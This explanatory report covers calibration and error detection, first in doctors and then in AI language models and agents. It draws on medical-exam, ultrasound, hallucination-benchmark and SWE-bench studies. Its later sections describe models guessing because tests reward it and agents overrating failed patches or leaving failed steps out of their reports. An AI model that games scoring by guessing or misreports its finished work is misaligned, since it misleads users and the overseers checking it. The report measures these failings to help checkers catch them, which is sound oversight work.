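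Some of the medical cases do look like candidates, including the two harder ones in the study by Meyer and colleagues. In *Survey of practitioners’ competency for diagnosis of acute diseases*, 85% of participants had trouble recognising a normal chest X-ray as normal. People taking a test of acute diseases expect to find one, so the normal X-ray was close to a trick question. A hospital would need to search its own records for such cases, because it could not find them from its doctors' doubts.

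### Overconfidence that comes from the test

Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that researchers will find a lot of overconfidence if they fill their tests with misleading questions. They suggested that people judge which of two cities is larger, for example, by using cues such as whether a city has a famous football team, and that their confidence reflects how reliable each cue generally is. Quiz writers tend to choose pairs for which the obvious cue fails, because those make interesting questions. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues drew pairs of German cities at random, the overconfidence almost disappeared.

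A related pattern is the hard–easy effect, in which people are most overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. The effect is partly arithmetic. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so when questions are sorted by accuracy, the less accurate group tends to show more overconfidence automatically. Limits on the scale also contribute, since someone who is right every time can't be overconfident. In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed studies that used two-choice general-knowledge questions and found that the hard–easy effect nearly vanished once they allowed for these problems. They also found less overconfidence with representative questions than with selected ones, and differences in difficulty could not fully explain the gap.

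Sorting people by their scores creates the same problem. Staal and colleagues had medical interns diagnose ten chest X-rays and found that the worst performers, who scored 4 or less, were overconfident, while the best, who scored 8 or more, were underconfident. But if every intern had the same 60% chance of getting each X-ray right, about one in six would score 4 or less and one in six would score 8 or more by luck. The unlucky interns would look overconfident and the lucky ones underconfident, even if they all gave identical confidence ratings. The same problem affects Kruger and Dunning's comparison, although it needn't explain their whole result.

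Ratings are also noisy. In 1994, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that the same set of judgements can look overconfident when researchers sort it by stated confidence and underconfident when they sort it by how often people were right. Random variation in the ratings alone can produce the apparent overconfidence. Suppose a doctor's real chance of being right is 60%, 70% or 80%, equally often, and her stated confidence is equally likely to be exact, 20 points too high or 20 points too low. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 70%, so she has no overall bias. Yet when she says 100%, she is right only 80% of the time, because she says 100% only when she overstates an 80% chance. Similarly, when she says 40%, she is right 60% of the time.

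This makes the error rate among completely certain diagnoses at Celje weaker evidence that doctors' judgment is biased. But noise can't explain overconfidence that remains when researchers average over all the answers, because random errors cancel out. Noise still matters to patients, since one in five of the diagnoses that the doctor in the example calls 100% certain is wrong, whatever the reason. It also makes the ranking less accurate. The doctor's AUROC would be 0.61 if she reported her real chances of being right, but is 0.55 with the noisy ratings.

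### Where confidence works

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied forecasters in Chicago and found that when they gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and know by the next day whether it rained. They also start from computer forecasts and records of how often it rains at that time of year, so daily feedback may not fully explain their good calibration.

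Confidence can also be a good guide to which medical images a reader has misread. *Learning Curve and Interobserver Agreement of Confocal Laser Endomicroscopy* tested people on microscopic images of the oesophagus, taken through an endoscope to find early cancer. Experienced readers were right about 93% of the time overall and 98.8% of the time when they were positively sure. For inexperienced readers, the figures were about 89% and 94.7%. When readers were positively sure, the error rate was therefore about four-fifths lower for the experienced group and about half as high for the inexperienced group. Readers also did better on images of excellent quality, and a checker could take image quality into account without asking anyone how sure they were.

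One way to use confidence is to have two people answer the same question independently and take the surer person's answer. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this by pairing people after they had answered alone. When the task was to spot an odd item in one of two displays, the better member of each pair was right 67.8% of the time on average, and the more confident answer was right 69.9%. Taking the most confident of three people's answers raised this to 71.9%.

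The gain depends on who tends to be surer when two people disagree. Let p be the chance that each person is right, and q the chance that the one who is right is the more confident when they disagree. If there are two possible answers and the two people make their mistakes independently, the more confident answer is right with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The rule therefore helps only if q is above one-half. Koriat also tested it on judgements of which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, again including misleading items that fool most people. On ordinary items, the more confident answer was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the better member of the pair. On misleading items, the figures were 19.9% and 26.6%. These results imply that q was roughly 0.62 on the ordinary items and 0.34 on the misleading ones, where taking the less confident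 answer would have worked better. Koriat's 2015 follow-up, *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, calls this amplification, because following the more confident person strengthens the group's existing tendency, whether right or wrong.

The rule also works less well when one person is much better than the other. If the better one is right with probability a and the other with probability b, the surer answer beats the better person's own answers only if

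q > a(1 − b) / (a + b − 2ab)

If two readers are equally accurate, q need only be above 0.5. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, q must be above 0.79, which is much harder to reach. Ralf Kurvers, Stefan Herzog, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found this pattern among doctors in 2016, using more than 20,000 diagnoses by over 140 doctors from mammograms and images of skin lesions. Choosing the more confident doctor's diagnosis could be more accurate than relying on the best doctor in a group if the doctors were similarly accurate, but not if their accuracy differed widely.

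In these successes, forecasters and image readers judge the same kind of case many times, and the evidence usually points to the right answer. The forecasters also find out quickly whether they were right. Pooling their judgments also requires that people be about equally good and use the confidence scale in similar ways. Koriat adjusted his participants' ratings to a common average and spread so that habitually confident people would not always win. A breast-screening clinic can meet most of these conditions, but a general physician who sees a rare disease once in ten years and never hears what happened to the patient meets almost none of them.

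### Attempts to bring them closer

If confidence comes from a story that fits too neatly, looking for evidence against it should help. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 skin conditions from a photograph. One group then listed what they could see for and against their diagnosis, and did the same for two alternatives they came up with. The other group looked for medical terms in a word puzzle. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence.

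The students who reflected got 49.7% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 38.4% in the other group. About half of that gap existed before anyone reflected, and the researchers had assigned whole teaching groups instead of randomising individuals. However, the difference in improvement between the groups was also significant. Confidence did not fall, averaging 64% among those who reflected and 59% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups remained overconfident, by 15 points among those who reflected and 20 points among the others.

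The researchers did not measure discrimination, but their results for easier and harder photographs offer some indirect evidence. With reflection, accuracy was 54 points lower on the harder photographs, while confidence was only 10 points lower. Without reflection, accuracy was 43 points lower and confidence 14 points lower. Reflection seems to have improved the students' diagnoses, mainly on the easier photographs, without making their doubts a better guide to which diagnoses were wrong.

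Feedback should help if doctors are overconfident because they don't learn of their mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues randomly assigned their 69 trainee general practitioners to see the correct diagnosis after each of the twelve cases or to continue without it. Accuracy was almost the same in both groups. The trainees who received feedback were slightly less overconfident on average, though not significantly. They were also significantly more underconfident about the cases they got right.

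Feedback may even have made the trainees' confidence less useful to a checker. Without feedback, their confidence averaged 6.5 out of 9 when they were right and 5.3 when they were wrong, a gap of 1.2 points. With feedback, the averages were 5.9 and 5.1, a gap of 0.8. The researchers did not test this change, so it may be due to chance, but it fits their suggestion that people who had seen their own mistakes became more cautious about everything. They offer a similar explanation for an earlier experiment in which feedback did improve calibration. The cases in that experiment were easy, so participants could have improved by learning that they were usually right and giving a high rating every time. Like Ada in the first section, they would then be well calibrated, but their ratings would not help a checker.

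Staal and colleagues had 125 Dutch interns diagnose 20 chest X-rays, randomising them to receive no feedback, a mark of right or wrong, or the correct diagnosis with an explanation. The interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback, choosing from the same five options. Accuracy was 49% in the group that had received no feedback, 65% in the group given marks alone and 68% in the group given explanations. Average confidence differed less, at 57% without feedback and 64% in both feedback groups. Interns who had received no feedback were therefore overconfident by 8 points, while those who had received it were underconfident by 1 to 4 points, mostly because they had become better at reading X-rays.

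The researchers reported that calibration improved, but they measured it with R², the share of variation in accuracy explained by differences in confidence. R² was 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 with marks and 0.19 with explanations. It does not measure calibration, since it can be 1 even if everyone is 30 points too confident. Here it appears to compare interns, so it is relevant to choosing whose work to check, not which X-rays. With about 40 interns in each group, a difference as large as the one between 0.05 and 0.19 would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

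The easiest remedy is to let doctors decide which diagnoses to recheck. Monteiro and colleagues asked 47 residents in Hamilton, Ontario, to diagnose 16 written cases quickly, then invited them to reconsider every case and change any diagnosis. The residents changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%. Sixteen wrong or partly right answers became fully right, and three right answers became wrong, so the share of fully correct diagnoses rose from 41.5% to 43.2%.

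About nine in ten of the diagnoses the residents changed had not been fully correct, compared with 59% of all diagnoses, but they changed only about 13% of the faulty ones. If we treat a change as a sign of doubt, its AUROC for detecting faulty diagnoses is about 0.55. This probably understates the residents' doubt, because someone can suspect a mistake without having a better diagnosis to suggest. They spent an average of 17 seconds on the second look, compared with 97 on the first. Residents who could reread the whole case made 38 of the 60 changes, but were no more accurate than those who saw only the main complaint and a photograph. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the residents mostly lacked knowledge, which more reflection could not supply.

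| Attempt | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reflection (Costa Filho and colleagues) | Higher: 49.7% against 38.4% | No clear change | Not measured |
| Correct answer after each case (Kuhn and colleagues) | No change | No clear change overall; more underconfidence on right answers | Not tested; gap between right and wrong answers 0.8 points against 1.2 |
| Marks or explanations on 20 X-rays (Staal and colleagues) | Higher: 65% and 68% against 49% | Average confidence closer to accuracy, mainly because accuracy rose | Not measured within each person's answers |
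| Self-chosen second look (Monteiro and colleagues) | Slightly higher: 43.2% against 41.5% | Not measured | Changes marked errors only weakly (AUROC about 0.55) |

Kuhn and colleagues suggest that feedback might work better if it taught doctors which signs predict a mistake. For example, experienced doctors sometimes notice that they have slowed down and take it as a warning that a case is difficult. Nobody has established which signs would work for trainees, and speed is not an obvious choice. In Hamilton, residents had initially spent only about ten seconds longer on the diagnoses they later changed than on those they kept, a difference that was not significant. On the misleading questions in Haifa, students answered faster when they were wrong.

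## How AI models express confidence and how well it marks their errors

A hospital can learn how sure a doctor is only by asking her or watching what she does. With an AI language model, the operator can also run the same case many times and can sometimes read the probabilities the model assigned to its answer. These measures of confidence often disagree, and some are much better than others at identifying errors.

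### Four ways to get a figure

An operator can ask any AI model to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100, even through an ordinary chat window. This takes one short extra request containing the question and answer, or almost no extra work if the model gives the rating along with its answer. But the model produces a rating such as "90" the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what should come next, so the number may not reflect how close the model came to giving a different answer.

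Token probabilities are one measure of a language model's confidence. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it must choose a letter from A to E and gives B a probability of 0.85, its confidence in B is 0.85. The model computes these probabilities anyway, but not every company that runs a model releases them.

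Sampling needs no special access. The operator puts the same question to the model ten or twenty times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and counts the largest group. The answers vary because the model picks each token partly by chance. But twenty answers take about twenty times as much computing as one. With free-text answers, a person or a program must also decide whether "heart attack" and "acute coronary syndrome" count as the same diagnosis.

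The last method is to train a separate predictor, or probe, on the model's internal states. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers and record its internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it finishes each answer. They then fit a simple classifier that predicts from those numbers whether the answer is right. A probe takes little compute to run, but setting it up requires access to the model's internals and a large set of marked answers. It may also fail on questions unlike those in its training set. Gulati and Wunder's probe, described in the first section, worked this way.

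### What seven answers out of ten mean

Suppose a model answers one written case ten times, diagnosing pneumonia seven times and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) three times. The agreement score is 0.7.

That number estimates how often this model, with this wording and these settings, would answer "pneumonia". The estimate is rough, because ten answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The rate also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. When the answer is a single token, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds. Odds of 7 to 3 would become 49 to 9, so about 84% of the answers would be "pneumonia", even with no new information about the patient.

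A score of 0.7 means that the model gave the same answer seven times out of ten, not that the patient has a 70% chance of having pneumonia or that the answer has a 70% chance of being right. To find the chance that the answer is right, the operator would need many cases with known diagnoses and the same score. If the majority answer was right in 110 of 200 such cases, a score of 0.7 would mean a 55% chance of being right.

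A model can give the same wrong answer ten times. Koriat's students were surest of popular answers, right or wrong, and sampling has a similar weakness because it measures how often one model gives an answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that repeated answers from several leading models of 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, agreed far more often than they were right.

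The three dissenting answers are useful too. If they all name pulmonary embolism, a doctor has a specific and dangerous alternative to rule out. If they name three different diseases, the model's answers are more scattered, but the majority share is still 0.7. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, distinguishes the two cases. With pᵢ as the share of samples that chose option i, and k options in all, one version is

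score = 1 − H / log₂ k, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A score of 1 means every answer was the same, and 0 means the answers were spread evenly over all the options. With five options, if seven of ten answers are the same, the score is 0.62 when the other three match each other and 0.42 when they all differ.

### Which figures find the errors

Early results favoured token probabilities over stated confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Miao Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that models' stated confidence was usually too high and mostly fell between 80% and 100%, though more capable models did better.

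Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from American medical licensing exams. All nine typically stated confidence above 80%, whether right or wrong. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered 89% of the questions correctly, had the highest AUROC on both measures.

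At the published rates, someone who reviewed every GPT-4o answer below the researchers' token-probability threshold would check 28% of the answers and find 87% of the errors, about three times as many as a random audit of the same size would find. With the threshold for stated confidence, she would check 38% of the answers and find 74% of the errors, about twice as many as a random audit. The researchers chose both thresholds using the same questions they tested them on, so both results are somewhat inflated.

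These models had to reply with a single letter and no explanation, which is the easiest setting for token probabilities. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) had ten open models write longer answers to 1,810 clinical questions. Token probabilities averaged over the whole answer did poorly, probably because most words in an explanation have little to do with which diagnosis is right. The entropy of ten sampled answers did best overall and worked well even for the smallest model. Confidence was not consistently more informative in models trained to reason at length.

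Token probabilities can also be misread as pre-test probabilities, meaning the chance that a patient has a disease before the doctor sees a test result. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn against this in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*. A model may give the word "pneumonia" a low probability only because it was about to write "lung infection".

For more recent models, the best comparison is by Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*. They ran four models 20 times each on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society's website. They tested stated confidence, agreement and a hybrid score, which multiplies the share of samples that chose an answer by the average confidence stated for it. If 12 of 20 samples choose an answer with an average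 confidence of 80%, its score is 0.6 × 80, or 48. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC.

| Model | Right, by majority of 20 | Confidence stated with first answer | Agreement among 20 answers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

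With only 94 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, so most of the differences within a row could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four models, is the clear exception. The confidence it stated with its first answer was almost useless for finding its errors, but agreement among its answers was a good guide. For GPT-5 and Claude, sampling twenty answers gave little or no clear advantage over asking once.

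The hybrid may do well because stated confidence can separate some of the cases that agreement alone cannot rank, those in which all 20 answers were the same. All four models often repeated their answers.

In other medical tests, stated confidence was nearly useless for spotting errors. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, three older models read children's wrist X-rays for fractures. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, much like Ada in the first section. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 56 when it was right and 65 when it was wrong. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a 2026 study of heart tracings, ChatGPT's confidence averaged 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong, while Gemini's averaged 93.9% and 92.7%. Both gaps were statistically significant but too small to help much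 in choosing which tracings to recheck.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found similarly small gaps between twelve models' confidence when right and when wrong. They used 655 licensing-exam questions, each in three wordings, and asked the models to divide 100% among the four options. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. If the ratings followed bell curves with the published averages and spreads, GPT-4o's AUROC would be about 0.60. It would be about 0.47 for Qwen2-7B, a small open model whose confidence was slightly higher when it was wrong.

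Across the twelve models, the less accurate ones tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B got 46% of the questions right with an average confidence of about 75%, while GPT-4o got 74% right with an average of 63%. A buyer who chose the more confident model would often get the worse one, as with Potchen's radiologists. Anyone who pools answers from several models should rank each model's answers separately, for the same reason a hospital should rank each doctor's diagnoses separately.

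The AUROC also depends on the test. For GPT-4o's stated confidence, it was 0.70 on the American exam questions and 0.60 on the ultrasound cases, where the model was right less than half the time. An operator therefore can't assume that a published AUROC will hold for her own cases.

Doctors and models can be compared only loosely on this measure, because they saw different cases. The AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.65 for doctors and students in the study by Friedman and colleagues, and between 0.53 and 0.72 for the stated confidence of the four models on the ultrasound cases. The figures for doctors come from a split between confident and doubtful, which creates many ties and probably makes their confidence look less informative than it was. Users of the Korean website had a median accuracy of 59% on the ultrasound cases, but Han and colleagues had no record of how sure those users were.

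### How far the numbers can be taken at face value

Stated confidence has become fairly well calibrated in some models. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions in each of 20 medical specialties. Average calibration error (ECE) was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o.

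The best of these results may be close to the lowest ECE that the test could measure. If a perfectly calibrated model divided 100 answers evenly among four confidence levels and got about 90% right at each, chance alone would make its accuracy at each level differ from its stated confidence, producing an ECE of about 0.05.

GPT-5 got 91% of the questions right, so, like Ada, it could have had an ECE near zero by stating 91% confidence every time. Boie and colleagues did not report an AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether a checker would find more errors among the less confident answers.

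A high ECE can come from underconfidence, as Ben's does, so an ECE of 0.10 does not show that at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong, which is how they interpret it.

The most useful finding for a checker is that calibration varied by specialty. Average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A rule such as "check everything below 90% confidence" would therefore miss more errors in preventive medicine than its users expected. The cause is unclear, but the preventive medicine questions may have been harder or their official answers more debatable.

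Rankings of models by calibration can also depend on the measure. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison on blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude had the better Brier score (0.047 against 0.056) and Gemini had the better ECE (0.083 against 0.251). The two measures can disagree because the Brier score reflects more than calibration.

Some alarming figures measure neither property. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested explanations of scan reports for patients, found that models gave 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence. This is a good reason to check confident answers too, but it doesn't by itself show that confidence was uninformative. The strongest correlation between confidence and accuracy in the same study was 0.124, which does suggest that confidence gave users very little information.

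The newest model in the ultrasound study came out in November 2025, and its developer and competitors have released several generations since. The most widely reported figure on uncertainty for the current leading models is how often they guess.

### Guessing and declining to answer

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 factual questions with open answers, and a model may decline any of them. The firm divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It calls the result the hallucination rate, but "guessing rate" is a plainer name for it:

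guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + declined)

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

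A guessing rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The net scores and accuracy figures for the two Gemini models are enough to estimate how many of every 100 questions each model answers correctly, answers wrongly or leaves unanswered.

| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
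|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Opus gives the most right answers but also the most wrong ones, so the best choice depends on the ratio of the harm a wrong answer does to the good a right answer does. Opus is best if that ratio is below about 0.6, Carbon is best between about 0.6 and 4, and Argon is best above about 4.

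The guessing rate measures how willing a model is to abstain, not its calibration or discrimination. Two models could each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If the first declines 36 of the other 40 and gets 4 wrong, its guessing rate is 10%. If it also states 90% confidence in all 64 answers it gives, its AUROC is 0.5. If the second never declines, its guessing rate is 100%, but if it states 95% confidence in its 60 right answers and 30% in its 40 wrong ones, its AUROC is 1.

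A user who ignores the ratings is much better off with the first model, which gives her 4 errors instead of 40. A checker who can review 40 answers would prefer the second, because she can use its ratings to find every error. The percentages that both models state, and so their calibration, could also change without affecting their guessing rates.

A model may decline questions it would have got right as well as ones it would have got wrong, and the guessing rate does not distinguish between them. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, however much it knew. Carbon answers about 12 or 13 more questions in every 100 than Argon and gets about 10 more right. Carbon may know more, but Argon could also have got about 10 more right by attempting another dozen questions on which it had an 80% chance of being right.

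### Why models guess, and attempts to stop them

Most tests of AI models give a mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model with even a 10% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that models keep making things up partly because developers tune them to do well on such tests. The same incentive arises in training if the reward counts only right answers.

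A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns 0, then answering with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing always raises a model's expected score. With a penalty of 1 point, as in the net score from Artificial Analysis, guessing raises it only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9 points, only when it is more than 90% likely. Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests state this threshold in their instructions, so that a model could adjust how readily it answers.

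A penalty doesn't ensure that the top model guesses rarely. Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on the net score even though its guessing rate was 88%, because it knew so many of the answers. Within a year Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, with a rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis changed some of the questions in between, but those changes probably don't fully explain such a large drop. A developer can therefore reduce guessing a great deal, although newer models don't always guess less. OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

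The weights in a combined index also affect whether a model gains by guessing. In its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and not guessing a weight of 5%. Although accuracy has twice the weight, guessing more is close to neutral for a model that rarely guesses. If Argon attempted ten more questions in every 100 and got five right, it would gain 0.5 points on the index for accuracy, but its guessing rate would rise from 4% to about 15% and it would lose about 0.55 points. Another tenth of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, which counts only right answers, so a model gains nothing there by declining. The firm's separate Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions from an earlier version of that test, with an option to decline.

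Developers can also reward the confidence figure itself. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models to state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

For a given p, this is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. Calibration improved with no loss of accuracy. But the reward can only draw out information that the model has. If nothing in its internal activity separates its right answers from its wrong ones, it can do no better than state its average accuracy every time, as Ada does.

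A diagnosis may be uncertain because the patient's record does not contain enough evidence to settle it. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could recognise such hospital records. Without extra training, the best model recognised them in under 6% of cases. After training on examples, the models did so in 59% to 66%. A warning that the evidence is insufficient could help a doctor decide which patients need another test, but it would not alert her when the model had misread a clear record.

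## Whether AI agents know when their finished work is wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools to search files, edit them or run programs. It delivers a result, such as a repaired program or a research report, usually with a statement that the job is done. Someone deciding whether to check that work can ask for a prediction of success before the agent starts, while it is working or after it has finished.

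An agent's finished task is harder to judge than a single answer. When a model answers a question about a written case, the person checking the answer has the same evidence as the model. An agent collects and interprets its own evidence, and chooses what goes into the report. If the report leaves out a failed step, the user may have no sign that anything went wrong.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an AI agent takes 20 steps to complete a task, has a 98% chance of getting each step right, and fails if any step is wrong. If the errors are independent, it has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of completing the task correctly. With 100 steps, the chance would be 13%. To succeed at 95% of its 20-step tasks, the agent would have to get 99.7% of the steps right.

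An agent can therefore be perfectly calibrated about each step and badly overconfident about the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines the two kinds of calibration separately. In simplified notation, they are

P(step is right | confidence in the step = p) = p

P(task succeeds | confidence in the task = r) = r

An agent's confidence in the whole task has to be calibrated separately at each point where someone asks for it, counting only the runs that reach that point. In the example, an agent that is 98% confident in every step is calibrated on steps, but if it also reports 98% confidence in the finished task, it is overconfident by 31 percentage points. Calibration on steps is also hard to measure, because someone has to define a successful step and mark each one.

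According to *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), existing methods typically judge an agent's confidence from its final action alone. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares scoring a whole run by the confidence in its last step, the average across its steps or the lowest of any step. The table applies these three methods to two invented runs and adds the product of the step confidences, which is the chance that every step is right if errors are independent. The run on the right has its weak step early.

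| Figure for the whole run | 20 steps at 98% | 19 steps at 99%, one at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 98% | 99% |
| Average | 98% | 97% |
| Lowest | 98% | 60% |
| Product | 67% | 50% |

A checker who looked only at the last step would review the wrong run first. The two runs have nearly the same average. Comparing their lowest figures identifies the riskier run, although the lowest figure is far too high as an estimate for the run on the left.

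The 67% figure is an illustration, because real errors are not independent. An agent that makes no mistakes on 90% of its tasks and gets 80% of the steps right on the rest also averages 98% per step, but it completes about 90% of its tasks. Agents can also repair their mistakes. If the agent in the original example noticed and fixed half of its errors, it would succeed 82% of the time, so knowing when it has gone wrong would help the agent as well as the person checking its work.

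### Predictions before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. The average solution changes about 107 lines of code in four files. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work, from the task and the existing code, or afterwards, with access to the proposed change (the patch). In a variant of the later review, the researchers told the copy to look for faults before giving its estimate. None of these reviewers could run the code.

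The table gives the average prediction, partly calculated from the published gaps between predicted and actual success, and the AUROC.

| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before | Predicted after | After, looking for faults | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC, looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
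| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

When rating finished patches, the ordinary reviewers were overconfident by 34 to 55 points, and their ratings were barely better than chance at separating good patches from bad ones. They rated 72% of the failed patches at least 70% likely to work, so a company that released every patch rated that highly without further checks would have released those failures too.

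Predictions made before the work had a higher AUROC for all three models, even though the reviewers had less information at that point. But the intervals are wide. Claude's runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would still all point the same way a quarter of the time.

Seeing the patch might make the reviewer's estimate less accurate because a patch can look like a solution even when it doesn't resolve the main difficulty. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser called qutebrowser. Before the work, the reviewer put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in other software and had nowhere to look it up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised its estimate to 82%, but the difficulty remained and the patch failed.

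Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of software problems. Each model estimated its own chance of success after every tool use and again after submitting its work. All ten were overconfident. The AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separated successes from failures, was significantly higher after submission than after the first step for only four models, all from OpenAI. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident as it worked.

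The two experiments gave somewhat different results on whether it is better to ask for an estimate early or late, which may be partly because "early" meant different things. The reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could explore the code at length before giving their first estimate, whereas the agents in the other experiment gave theirs after a single step. An early estimate may be useful only if the agent has studied the task first.

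These models are about a year old or more, and newer ones solve more tasks of this kind. Their higher success rate will by itself reduce overconfidence, even if the agents get no better at telling which patches are wrong, so a buyer told that a new agent is better calibrated should also ask for its AUROC. Barkan and colleagues also tested predictions on 1,140 short programming tasks, where most models did better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting, although the Claude models showed an improving trend.

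### Doubt during the work

An operator would save money if falling confidence showed which runs to stop. Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude.

These falls in confidence were almost useless as a warning, because confidence also fell in successful runs. Claude's confidence fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed. Stopping the runs with the largest falls would have discarded a slightly larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones. Some of the doubt may have come from the wording of the request, which included an instruction to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion.

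Three-quarters of the way through a run, Claude's predictions were 10 points too low. After the patch was complete, a reviewer based on the same model estimated an average 61% chance of success, which was 34 points too high. An operator could therefore get a pessimistic or optimistic figure from this model by choosing when and how to ask. The AUROC was close to 0.5, the level of chance, both times. Gemini was more useful in the middle of a run, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

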